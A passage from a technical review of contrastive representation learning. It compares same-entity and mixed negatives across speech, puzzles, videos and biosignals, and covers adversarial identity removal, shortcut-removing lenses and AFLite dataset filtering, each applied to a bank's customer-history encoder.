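When van den Oord and colleagues introduced CPC, they varied where the negatives came from and measured how accurately a linear probe identified phones.

| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Several speakers, including the current recording | 64.6% |
| Several speakers, excluding the current recording | 57.3% |
| Same speaker, including the current recording | 65.5% |
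| Same speaker, excluding the current recording | 64.6% |
| Current recording only | 65.2% |

Leaving out the current recording lowered performance by 7.3 points when the other negatives came from several speakers, but by only 0.9 when they came from the same speaker. So the gain came mainly from having some negatives with the same voice, and also removing the other speakers added less than a point.

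A rough calculation shows why mixed negatives did so well. Van den Oord and colleagues drew negatives from batches of eight recordings, each with 128 vectors. If every vector in a batch is a candidate and the eight speakers are different, 128 of the 1,024 candidates have the right voice. A model that recognised only the voice would have a loss of log 128, or 4.85, compared with 6.93 at chance, so it could still lower its loss a lot by learning phones. Without negatives from the current recording, the same model could reach a loss of zero.

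The encoder trained that way still reached 57.3%, about twice the 27.6% of an untrained network, so it learned a good deal about phones even though the loss no longer required it to.

Representations from the standard version, which uses mixed negatives, identified the speaker 97.4% of the time, so that version kept both kinds of information. Van den Oord and colleagues don't report speaker accuracy for the other versions, so their results don't show whether same-speaker negatives removed information about the speaker's voice.

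Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*. They trained CPC models on 360 hours of speech from 921 people, with nine negatives per anchor, and tested them on a different collection of recordings. The table gives the error rates of a linear phone classifier for different prediction distances.

| Training | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
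|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, negatives from the whole batch | 51.3% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 54.6% |
| CPC, negatives from the same utterance | 47.5% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| Predicting the sound spectrum, no negatives | 36.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 37.7% |

Same-utterance negatives helped at every distance, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. The same classifier had an error rate of 50.0% on the raw spectrum, so CPC with negatives from the whole batch was mostly no better than its input. Chung and colleagues had standardised the spectrum for each speaker beforehand, which removes some of the differences between voices and may have narrowed the gap.

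Predicting the spectrum directly did far better than either kind of CPC. It also had a lower error rate in speaker verification, at 4.07% for its best result, with one layer, compared with 5.00% for the best CPC model. Chung and colleagues argue that a contrastive model needs to keep only the information that separates the target from the negatives, whereas a model that predicts the frame has to keep whatever determines the frame.

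#### When the representation has little room

The choice of negatives mattered much more in a model that could store little about each moment. Van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020), in *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*, wanted to find phone-like units in untranscribed speech. They modified CPC to replace each vector with the nearest of 512 learned codes, so each code carries at most 9 bits. They drew the negatives from other recordings, either by the same speaker or by a mix of speakers.

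| Model and negatives | Speaker accuracy | ABX error across speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Codes, same speaker | 47.4% | 13.4% |
| Codes, mixed speakers | 80.3% | 36.2% |
| No codes, same speaker | 99.7% | 16.4% |

The raw spectrogram had an ABX error of 27.0%. Training with negatives from mixed speakers produced codes that distinguished phones less well than the spectrogram did, while training with same-speaker negatives reduced the error to half the spectrogram's. The encoder probably could not fit everything into 9 bits, so it encoded the voice when that was enough to identify the positive.

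The last row shows that same-speaker negatives do not necessarily remove identity. Without the codes, a probe could still identify the speaker almost every time. These negatives remove the incentive to encode the voice, but the loss does not penalise an encoder with spare capacity for keeping it.

Identity information that remains after training with same-entity negatives can still cause problems later. In 2021, van Niekerk and colleagues studied a large CPC model trained with same-speaker negatives. Standardising its vectors for each speaker hardly changed the ABX error on the vectors themselves, but reduced the error measured after clustering by more than 13% in relative terms. A bank that plans to sort its customers' weeks into a few dozen types should first check how much identity information is left.

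#### Practice in speech recognition

Speech-recognition researchers have largely adopted same-recording negatives. *wav2vec* (2019) drew ten for each prediction. Its successor, *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), hides parts of a recording and has the model pick the right content for a gap from among the contents of other gaps. The recogniser built on the model had a word error rate of 8.12% with 200 negatives from the same recording, compared with 8.79% with 50 from the same recording and 50 from the rest of the batch. The suggested reason is that candidates from other recordings are too easy to rule out, and *Wav2vec-Switch* (2021) mentions features of the speaker and surroundings.

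The size of the benefit varies with the data, for reasons that are not always clear. Bhati, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning*, used contrastive training to find the boundaries between phones. Switching from mixed to same-utterance negatives raised their boundary detection score, out of 100, only from 86.3 to 86.7 on the TIMIT speech collection, but from 72.0 to 80.2 on Buckeye.

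### Puzzles whose layout never changes

The standard method worked reasonably well in speech, where same-entity negatives improved it, but it failed in Sokoban. Ziarko and colleagues wanted the distance between two positions' representations to reflect the number of moves between them, so that a program could solve a puzzle by moving towards the goal. An encoder trained with negatives from other games learned to recognise the walls instead, so its distances had little to do with the number of moves.

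Their idealised objective needs negatives with the same walls, and a program that sees a board for the first time can't know which parts of it will stay fixed. The practical version avoids this by changing how they fill a batch:

1. Choose fewer games than the batch has room for.
2. Take several positive pairs from each game, each consisting of a position and a later one.
3. Train with InfoNCE as usual, with all the other pairs in the batch supplying negatives.

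The repetition factor is the number of pairs per game, and a factor of 2 improved results on all the puzzles tested. A batch of 512 pairs then contains 256 games with two pairs each, so each anchor has one negative from its own game and 510 from others. That one negative raises the lowest loss achievable from identity alone from zero to log 2, or 0.69, because a model that encodes only the walls can't distinguish it from the positive and has to guess between the two.

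To measure the result, the researchers ranked the positions in a game by their distance from the final one and compared this ranking with the true order. Separate short training runs suggest this measure is sensible, since the rank correlation predicted how many puzzles a model could solve (with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the puzzle). In Sokoban, the rank correlation was low for the standard method and much higher with the new batches.

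They then used the distances to guide a search on five puzzles. The new method was among the best on all five and strictly the best on two. Its largest gains over standard contrastive training were in Sokoban and in Digit Jumper, where the number in each cell is the distance the player may jump. Only these two puzzles have a layout that stays fixed throughout a game, so the theory predicts the largest gains there.

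The Rubik's Cube has no fixed part, but the method helped there too. With a budget of 6,000 positions, the search solved 63% of scrambled cubes, compared with 54% for the standard method. A single turn leaves most of the cube unchanged, and for well-scrambled cubes, counting the stickers that differ classifies pairs of positions with 90% accuracy. The unchanged stickers work like a temporary identifier. A bank customer's favourite supermarket works similarly, since it may stay the same for years without being permanent.

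Without search, the program moved to whichever neighbouring position looked closest to the goal. It solved every cube this way within 6,000 moves, and nearly every instance of three other puzzles. It often failed in Sokoban, probably because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The table shows the average length of these solutions.

| Puzzle | Some negatives from the same game | Negatives from other games only | Supervised distance prediction |
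|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 449 moves | 1,830 moves | no solutions |
| 15-puzzle | 82 moves | 120 moves | 1,054 moves |

No cube needs more than 26 moves, so 449 is still a lot of wandering.

Besides puzzles, Ziarko and colleagues used recordings of a robotic hand at work. The rank correlation rose from between 0.5 and 0.8 to more than 0.9. They found this a little surprising and suggest that the hand's starting position, which differs between recordings, acts as an identifier that slowly fades.

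### Noise that stays fixed within a trajectory

Physical systems allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add an identifier and control how long it lasts. Sobal, SV and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, generated short videos of a dot moving across a square and added noise to the background. The noise either changed with every frame or stayed fixed within each video and differed between videos. The model predicted the representations of later frames from the first frame and the dot's movements. A linear probe then tested whether the dot's position could be recovered from the representations.

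The contrastive model performed well with changing noise but failed with fixed noise, even though Sobal and colleagues pretrained it on a million videos and tuned the settings separately for each noise level.

To show that the loss allows this failure, they construct an encoder that ignores the dot and copies some of the background's noise values into its output. The noise doesn't change during a video, so the model predicts every later representation perfectly by repeating the current one. The noise is random across videos, so the representations are also evenly spread. These two properties minimise InfoNCE as the number of negatives grows.

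The same construction works for VICReg, a loss that has no negatives. VICReg requires each output number to vary across the batch and different output numbers to be uncorrelated, and random noise satisfies both conditions. VICReg also failed in the experiments, but a model trained to reconstruct the frames located the dot well in fixed noise unless the noise was very bright.

Gulati and Nemenman repeated the moving-dot experiment and added videos of a real pendulum, with a different type of network. In each case, they compared the standard negatives, which were frames at the same time step from other videos, with negatives drawn from other time steps of the same video.

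With fixed noise and negatives from other videos, the probe's error grew with the strength of the noise until it was close to that of random guessing. With negatives from the same video, the error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the dot's position or the pendulum's angle.

When the pendulum encoder had only two output numbers and the videos had no noise, its representations formed a ring, and a point's place on the ring followed the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise and negatives from other videos, the ring broke into a separate cluster for each video. Points within a cluster still traced the local motion, but the arcs from different videos didn't line up, so a probe couldn't read the angle from them. Drawing the negatives from the same video restored the ring.

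#### Noise that changes about once per trajectory

Gulati and Nemenman also tried noise that changes gradually. Leaving out its average value, the noise at each pixel follows

$$\eta_t = \alpha\,\eta_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\xi_t$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the noise is new in every frame, and with $\alpha = 1$ it never changes. In between, it persists for roughly $\tau = -1/\ln \alpha$ frames.

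With negatives from other videos, the error rose steadily as the noise became more persistent. When the negatives came from the same video, the error was low at both extremes of persistence and highest when $\tau$ was close to the length of the video, or an $\alpha$ of about 0.94 for the 17-frame videos. Noise like this barely changes between neighbouring frames, so it helps match them, but it changes enough over the whole video to rule out distant frames.

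Suppose a bank customer moves house halfway through a two-year history. The model can then use the local shops in the anchor to identify whether it dates from before or after the move, and rule out about half of the negatives without learning anything about debt or income.

Longer videos reduced the error peak but did not eliminate it. The excess over the supervised network's error fell roughly as a power of the video's length, while negatives from other videos gave no improvement at any length.

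For every condition of the moving-dot experiment, Gulati and Nemenman trained 50 models with different settings and reported the one with the lowest probe error. This selection favors both methods equally. The five best models gave similar results, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a single lucky run. But choosing them required knowing where the dot was, and a bank without labels couldn't select models this way.

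### Short, steady and repetitive histories

An encoder can learn from same-entity negatives only about changes that occur within the histories it sees. A customer with twelve monthly windows supplies at most eleven negatives, so the bound can't exceed log 12, or 3.6 bits. A dormant account provides almost no changes to learn from, however long it has been open. Gulati and Nemenman make the same point about a trajectory that stays in one place. The moving dot in their experiment explores most of the square, which suits the method unusually well.

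Drawing negatives from the same entity may work poorly on bank histories. In the transactions Surkov and colleagues examined, most customers' behavior changed very little over time, and one week looked much like another. The model then has to tell apart weeks that differ mainly by chance, and it may learn those chance differences. None of the experiments in this section used bank transactions.

Repetition causes a related problem. A pendulum returns to the same state every period, and same-trajectory training treats the repeated states as negatives. Similarly, if a customer is paid monthly and the true continuation is a payday week, the year's eleven other payday weeks are negatives. If all twelve are alike, even a perfect model can do no better than chance among them, for a loss of 2.48, and training keeps pushing it to find some difference.

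Gulati and Nemenman recommend keeping each trajectory within one period, which would leave about four weekly windows for this customer. Removing the other payday weeks from the negatives would be worse, because the positive would then be the only payday week among the candidates and the model could identify it from the number of days since the last salary.

### Time as the new shortcut

Candidates from the same entity share an identity but differ in when they happened. Moon and colleagues found that a language model trained with negatives from the same text learned to match positions and ignored the content.

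The conditional objective can reward an encoder for identifying when a window occurred. Suppose $C$ identifies the customer exactly and the bank has one recorded history of 104 weeks, no two of them identical. Given that history, the only unknown about a window is its week. The anchor identifies the week and so determines its continuation. The conditional information is then about log 104, or 6.7 bits, even if only 2 bits reflect regularities that carry over to other customers. An encoder can't memorise every history, but it can use a date or a transaction counter to locate a window in any of them.

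As in the retrieval test, the bank should therefore remove dates and counters first. That still leaves gradual trends such as rising prices or a growing savings balance. The bank wants the encoder to learn some of these trends, so it shouldn't remove them all.

The usual design, which draws negatives from other trajectories at the same time step, has the opposite weakness. Gulati and Nemenman point out that all the candidates then share the same time, so the bound concerns predictive information given the time. With same-trajectory negatives, it concerns predictive information given the trajectory.

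A bank knows its customers' static fields, which allows a compromise that a video researcher lacks. It could draw negatives from other customers with the same branch, age band, occupation group and joining year, all in the same calendar week. This is Ziarko and colleagues' idealised objective with $C$ standing for the fields and the date. Neither the fields nor the date would help the model pick out the positive, and one payday week would never be a negative for another from the same customer. The customers' habits would still differ, so the bank would have to test whether the model had switched to using those.

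### When the bank needs identity

Robinson and colleagues' second proposition implies that same-customer negatives can make the encoder lose information about the customer's habits, which a fraud model needs. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), a review of the field, likewise cautions that same-utterance negatives bias a model towards ignoring the speaker, which may not suit the application.

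In practice, identity seems to be only partly lost. One example is the speaker probe that was right 99.7% of the time. Another is *Divide and Contrast* (Shamba, Bach and Taylor, 2026), which trains encoders for sensor data such as movement and heart recordings. It cuts each recording into two to ten overlapping blocks. The positive for a block is the one before it, and all the negatives come from the same recording. A linear probe then classifies whole recordings, for instance by the person's activity.

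The probe classified activities with an average accuracy of 83.1% over six datasets, compared with 78.6% for an untrained network and 81.2% for the best of nine other pretraining methods. Strictly, the encoder should have ignored the activity, because an activity that lasts for the whole recording is a static attribute. It probably didn't because walking and cycling differ in how the signal changes, so an encoder that represents those changes also captures the activity. The same may be true of a customer's habits if they affect the timing of payments, but not of a birth year.

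These figures don't isolate the effect of the negatives, because the methods also differ in how they choose positives and divide up the recordings. The overlap between neighbouring blocks may matter too. They share up to half of their data, which gives the encoder an easy way to match them, although accuracy was 1.9 points lower without the overlap. Shamba and colleagues think the method may not suit forecasting, which needs finer detail about what comes next, and this is a serious concern for a bank that wants to predict defaults.

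### Mixing both kinds of negative

A bank that needs to capture habits as well as changes can draw negatives from both the same customer and other customers. If $k$ of an anchor's 255 negatives come from the same customer, and the model can use identity to rule out all the others, the lowest loss it can reach from identity alone is $\log(1+k)$. The table shows how this divides the chance loss of 5.55 nats.

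| Same-customer negatives | Reduction available from identity | Remainder for dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 127 | 0.69 | 4.85 |
| 255 | 0 | 5.55 |

The last column is an upper limit, because a model can't gain more information from the dynamics than they contain. If past spending gives 2 bits (1.39 nats) of information about future spending, the limit exceeds that amount after the first few same-customer negatives. Ryu and colleagues' figures for a true value of 2 bits suggest that returns diminish quickly. The model could gain up to 1.19 bits with three same-customer negatives and up to 1.93 bits with 63.

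The best mixture varied between experiments. In *wav2vec 2.0*, replacing some same-recording negatives with others from the batch made recognition worse. CPC's phone accuracy fell by less than a point with mixed negatives, and speakers could still be identified from its representations. In the puzzles, using only same-game negatives made performance worse, as did a high repetition factor in many cases, though performance on Sokoban fell only slightly.

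The different goals may explain some of this. Speech recognition doesn't require identifying the speaker, so negatives that reward learning the voice don't help. A puzzle solver has to compare positions across a huge number of possible boards, most of which never appear together in one game. Gulati and Nemenman succeeded with only same-trajectory negatives, but their probes predicted a position or an angle that varied widely within each video.

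How the negatives enter the batch also matters. Ziarko and colleagues tried adding one extra position from the same game to each anchor's negatives, without making it part of a positive pair. This didn't work in Sokoban. On the Rubik's Cube, it matched their method for lightly scrambled cubes once they had scaled down the extra scores, but fell behind on harder ones. They argue that the loss pushes the extra position away from the anchor while nothing pulls it towards its own neighbours, so it can drift arbitrarily far. If every negative also belongs to a positive pair, the pull towards its partner prevents this drift.

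To do this, the bank could fill a batch of 256 pairs with, for example, 16 pairs from each of 16 customers. Every anchor then has 15 negatives from its own customer and 240 from others, as in the middle row of the table. Each customer's pairs should come from well-separated parts of their history, because if two pairs overlapped, an anchor's positive and one of its negatives would be nearly identical. Customers with short histories can't supply 16 separate pairs, so the bank would have to use fewer pairs for them or accept a model trained mostly on long-standing customers.

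Gulati and Nemenman suggest changing the mixture of negatives on a schedule during training, but leave this for future work. One option would be to start with same-customer negatives, so that the encoder can learn some dynamics before identity becomes useful. Gradient starvation is a reason to think the order could matter.

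## Adversarial training and adversarial filtering

Same-customer negatives remove the reward for encoding identity, but an encoder with spare capacity may still encode it. Adversarial training penalizes this. A second network, the adversary, learns to identify the customer from the representation, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.

Researchers also use "adversarial" for methods that make a model's training task harder by altering its inputs or representations, and for algorithms that delete easy examples from a dataset. These methods have little in common beyond the name, and a bank could use any one of them without the others.

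### Penalising identity with a second network

Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*, trained an adversary on brain (EEG) and heart (ECG) recordings. Because signals and sensor placement vary from person to person, the researchers expected ordinary contrastive training to learn mostly who was wearing the sensors.

Their encoder $G$ learns to match two altered copies of the same short window. The adversary reads the encoder's output and gives each person a probability of being the one recorded. Let $q_i$ be the probability it gives to the right person for window $i$. Training has two parts:

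1. With the encoder fixed, the adversary learns to minimise $-\log q_i$, the usual cross-entropy.
2. With the adversary fixed, the encoder learns to minimise

$$\ell_i + \lambda\,r_i, \qquad r_i = -\log(1 - q_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the InfoNCE loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is 2.30 if the adversary assigns the right person a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 if it assigns equal probability to all 90 people.

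For the EEG experiment, Cheng and colleagues pretrained on recordings of 90 volunteers who moved, or imagined moving, their fists or feet. They then trained linear probes on part of the recordings of 16 other people and tested the probes on the rest. One probe identified which of four movements the person was imagining, and another identified the person.

| Pretraining | Movement (4 classes) | Person (16 people) |
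|---|---|---|
| None (random encoder) | 32.9% | 55.9% |
| Contrastive | 46.6% | 88.6% |
| Contrastive, negatives from the same person | 46.4% | 68.4% |
| Contrastive with adversary | 50.3% | 73.0% |

The adversary improved movement accuracy by 3.7 points. Results varied by 2 to 3 points between the ten runs of each method, so the gain is probably real. But the probe still identified the right person 73.0% of the time, when guessing would give 6%. Same-person negatives removed more identity information but didn't improve movement accuracy, so removing more of it doesn't necessarily help more.

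The adversary's gain also disappeared when the movement probe learned from many people's labels instead of a few. After training on labels from all 90 volunteers, probes on the three contrastive encoders scored between 49.4% and 49.9% on the 16 new people. A bank has millions of customers but perhaps only a few hundred confirmed frauds, so it isn't obvious which case it resembles.

The ECG experiment was harder because the labels were unevenly spread over the 47 people, so a person's identity helped predict the diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues therefore varied the weight of the penalty.

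| Weight $\lambda$ | Type of heartbeat (balanced accuracy) | Heart rhythm (balanced accuracy) | Person (22 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 66.3% | 49.4% | 84.7% |
| 0.001 | 63.5% | 52.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.01 | 69.8% | 52.3% | 82.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.6% | 51.0% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 64.3% | 49.7% | 76.1% |

The full penalty, which had worked for EEG, scored slightly lower on heartbeats than training without an adversary. The best score came from a weight that lowered identity accuracy by less than two points. Individual runs varied by 3 to 8 points, so the exact order of the rows is unreliable. Still, a bank should expect a similar conflict if a small group of customers accounts for most defaults.

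Identity remains prominent in newer EEG models too, as *DEFT* (2026) found.

### Why identity can survive a failed adversary

A representation may still contain identity even if the adversary's accuracy falls to chance. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on networks that predicted either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary predicted the tweet's author's race (inferred from location and wording), gender or age, each with two equally common values.

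In the sentiment experiment, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same data. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets that were not in the encoder's training data. They found the same kind of gap in every setting.

| Task | Author's attribute | Recovered, no adversary | Recovered, after adversary | Task accuracy |
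|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed everything.

Information theory explains part of this. Let $Z$ be the representation, $C$ the customer's identity and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the adversary's cross-entropy. No classifier can have a cross-entropy below the uncertainty about $C$ that remains given $Z$, so

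$$I(Z; C) \;\ge\; H(C) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The adversary's success therefore proves that identity is present, but its failure does not rule identity out. When the adversary performs at chance, the right-hand side is zero, which gives no new information because mutual information is never negative.

The adversary also has to keep adapting as the encoder changes. Suppose the encoder places one customer's windows in one region and another's in a second, and the adversary has learned which region belongs to which customer. If the encoder swaps the regions, the adversary misclassifies both customers' windows and the penalty drops almost to zero, even though the representation separates the customers as well as before. A new classifier trained on the frozen encoder would learn the new arrangement.

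The bank should therefore freeze the encoder and train new classifiers on it, including nonlinear ones, which can find identity information that linear probes miss.

With ordinary negatives, the adversary also conflicts with the contrastive loss. An encoder that matches the four static fields from the earlier example can reach a loss of 0.02. If it dropped identity completely and kept only dynamics that provide 1.39 nats of information, its loss could not fall below 5.55 − 1.39 = 4.16. The adversarial penalty would have to outweigh that increase for the encoder to drop identity. Same-customer negatives remove this conflict because identity no longer lowers the contrastive loss, so the two remedies could work well together.

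Adversarial training is also hard to scale, because an adversary that classifies sequences by customer needs a million outputs for a million customers. The bank could have it predict branch and age band instead, but training would then not penalize the encoder for representing habits unrelated to those fields.

### Altering the input with a learned lens

A bank may not know which features its model uses as shortcuts. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, had a network find them. Their *lens* makes small changes to each image before the encoder sees it, and learns to make the encoder's training task harder. If $V(x_i)$ is the altered image, the lens minimises

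$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_i \lVert x_i - V(x_i) \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the lens for raising the encoder's loss, and the second, with weight $\gamma$, penalizes changes to the image. The encoder trains on the altered images at the same time. The method assumes that features easy for the encoder to use are also easy for the lens to remove.

They first tested the lens with a planted shortcut, a small arrow that gave away the image's orientation. The encoder had to predict how far they had rotated a small photograph, a task meant to teach it about objects. A linear probe on the resulting representations classified the object correctly 17.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% when the training images had no arrow. With the lens, accuracy recovered to 76.8%.

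On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the lens raised probe accuracy by 1.83 to 3.69 points across four training tasks. In the rotation task, it hid watermarks, whose text orientation reveals the answer. In a task that required telling altered copies of the same image from other images, it shifted the colour of the whole picture, which suggests that the encoder had been matching average colours.

With SimCLR, the lens did not improve ImageNet accuracy at any setting. It mainly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, which SimCLR's hand-designed augmentations already do. When Minderer and colleagues removed those augmentations, the lens improved accuracy, but not above the original result. The lens did raise the average score on 19 other tasks from 48.8 to 51.5, although the score on natural images fell slightly.

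A lens for bank data would probably start with the branch code, since altering one column adds little to the reconstruction loss. If all 50 transactions in a sequence repeat the code, hiding it adds 50 times as much loss as hiding it in one transaction. Hiding habits, which are spread across many payments, would add even more. Minderer and colleagues found a similar limit with colour. Standardising the colours of image patches by hand remained important because shifting a whole image's colour adds a lot to the loss.

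The lens also can't distinguish a shortcut from a useful feature. In the rotation task, it altered animals' eyes and feet as well as watermarks. Minderer and colleagues therefore fed the encoder both original and altered images in most experiments, and gave their probes the representations of both. For a bank, the original windows would still reward matching by identity, so including them would make the lens less effective against the shortcut.

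### Perturbing the representations

Implicit feature modification, from Robinson and colleagues, makes the task harder without altering the input. It moves the representation of every negative towards the anchor and that of the positive away from it, so the features the encoder currently uses separate the positive from the negatives less clearly.

The best small move has a simple form. Let $v$, $v^+$ and $v_j^-$ be the representations of the anchor, the positive and negative $j$, with $v$ of length 1. The loss rises fastest when each negative moves in the direction of $v$ and the positive moves in the direction of $-v$. A move of length $\varepsilon$ therefore adds $\varepsilon$ to each negative's similarity to the anchor and subtracts it from the positive's. Since a score here is the similarity divided by the temperature $\tau$, the new scores are

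$$s_j' = s_j + \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}, \qquad s_+' = s_+ - \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a temperature of 0.2, the positive's score drops by 0.5 and each negative's score rises by 0.5. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, this raises the loss from 0.44 to 0.92, so the anchor provides a training signal for longer. Robinson and colleagues train on the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

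On Trifeature, the method improved colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested, whereas hard negatives had improved some features at the expense of others. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, it raised the share of variation explained in one measure of lung function from 0.566 to 0.615, but most other outcomes changed little.

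Putting the new scores into InfoNCE shows why a bank should expect less from this method:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\varepsilon} = \log\left(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau} \sum_j e^{s_j - s_+}\right)$$

The sum runs over the negatives, so this is the ordinary loss with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. In the example, the factor is 2.72, so 255 negatives count as 693. The extra copies add no new customers, so if no negative shares the anchor's static fields, identity still separates the positive from all of them. For the bank's four fields, the identity-only floor rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. The features in Trifeature were all equally constant between the two views, so the encoder could use any of them to match an image. A customer's activity changes between views, which makes it much harder to match on than the static fields.

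A newer method treats whatever a network learns early as a likely shortcut. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) trains a small image classifier to imitate a large one while pushing it away from the features the large one had 15% of the way through training. The method beat standard imitation on 12 of 13 pairs of networks, often by about a point or less. The small network's robustness to corrupted images was mixed. The method relies on the large network having mostly stopped using shortcuts by the end of training. That may not be true of the bank's encoder, which might depend on branch codes as much at the end of training as it did early on.

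### How AFLite removes easy examples

Adversarial filtering changes the dataset rather than the training objective. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a filtering algorithm called AFLite along with a test of common sense. Each problem in the test was a sentence with a gap and two options for filling it. Because crowd workers had written the problems, the researchers expected unintended clues to the answers, like those in natural language inference datasets.

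AFLite works as follows, with the settings they used:

1. Fine-tune a language model, RoBERTa, on 6,000 of the 53,000 problems, then discard those 6,000.
2. Use it to turn every remaining problem into an embedding, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Choose 10,000 problems at random, train a logistic regression on their embeddings and predict the answers to all the others. Repeat this 64 times with new random choices.
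4. Score each problem by the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that didn't train on it.
5. Delete the 500 problems with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer score at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3, and stop once a round deletes fewer than 500 problems or no more than 10,000 remain.

The classifiers are deliberately weak linear models trained on fixed embeddings. If they reliably predict the answer to a problem, the algorithm treats that problem as too easy. Retraining them in every round matters because removing one shortcut can leave another as the best remaining cue.

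The final dataset kept 12,282 problems and removed about 31,000. On the test problems that were kept, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%, but RoBERTa had also trained on the removed problems. With about 10,000 training problems, the filter had removed most of what the model could learn from. RoBERTa did no better than chance when it trained only on the 9,248 training problems that were kept, but it scored 74.7% when it trained on 10,234 problems from the larger pool.

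*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras et al., 2020) gives AFLite a formal goal. For a subset $S$ of the data, let $R(S)$ be the expected accuracy of a simple classifier trained on one part of $S$ and tested on the rest. The ideal filter would find the subset of at least $n$ examples with the lowest $R(S)$. Checking every subset is infeasible, so AFLite approximates this filter by repeatedly deleting the most predictable examples.

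They applied it to SNLI and ImageNet and compared the result with random subsets of the same size.

| Model or group | Full data | Random subset | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa without the premise | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| SNLI, people | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |

The smaller amount of data explains only a small part of the drop. The filter weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut without anyone having to describe it. Some cues remained, since 48.5% is still well above one third.

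Filtering the training data also helped models on some other tests. After training on a filtered third of SNLI, RoBERTa improved on all three parts of HANS, which tests whether models rely on overlapping words and similar sentence structure. On one part, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. The result was weaker on ImageNet, where training on the images AFLite kept worked better than training on a random subset but worse than training on the full dataset. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, a model trained on the filtered 40% of images scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for all the images.

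### The case against filtering

A filter might remove the examples that one model gets right and keep those it happens to get wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering only the test data of four language datasets, using embeddings from each of 18 models in turn.

Stronger filter models made the tests harder for nearly all the models evaluated. On MultiNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest filter model. But the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Apart from the weakest, models usually fell several places when the filter used the same base model as they did, and none rose.

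The surviving examples were also the ones on which human annotators agreed least. Some may be difficult, while others are ambiguous or mislabeled. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, which suggests the same, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove examples that are simply easy. One problem that Sakaguchi and colleagues list as biased contrasts a climber on beginners' walls with one on advanced walls and asks who was weak. The answer can be guessed because it shares the negative tone of "beginners", but a person would probably consider the question fair.

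Each part of the objection has a reply. Filtering isn't purely specific to one model, since even a much weaker filter lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI to 78.9%. Phang and colleagues point out that some instability in rankings is expected once most models are close to guessing. They also see value in ambiguous examples if the test compares a model's answers with the full spread of human answers. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl accept the concerns that motivate filtering but argue for addressing them directly, for instance with consistent labels and tests that cover the relevant aspects of language.

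Rankings don't matter for a bank that only wants better training data. The loss of valid examples does.

### Filtering a bank's negatives

The bank could adapt AFLite to contrastive training by filtering negatives with a model that takes only the static fields as input. It would train this model on some customers, apply it to others and drop every negative that the model confidently rejects. The remaining negatives are those the model can't rule out from the static fields.

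Suppose the bank uses the four fields with ten equally common values each. Its first static-only model might confidently reject any negative that differs from the anchor in two or more fields. On average, 0.94 of 255 random negatives would remain. Only one in 37 of those would match the anchor on all four fields, and the rest would differ in one. After retraining on the remaining candidates, the model would learn to use that one difference, and the bank would drop those negatives too, leaving only negatives that share all four of the anchor's values.

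Filtering therefore leads to the attribute-matched negatives described earlier. With 255 such negatives, the lowest loss a model can reach using only the identity information in these fields rises from 0.02 to the chance level of 5.55.

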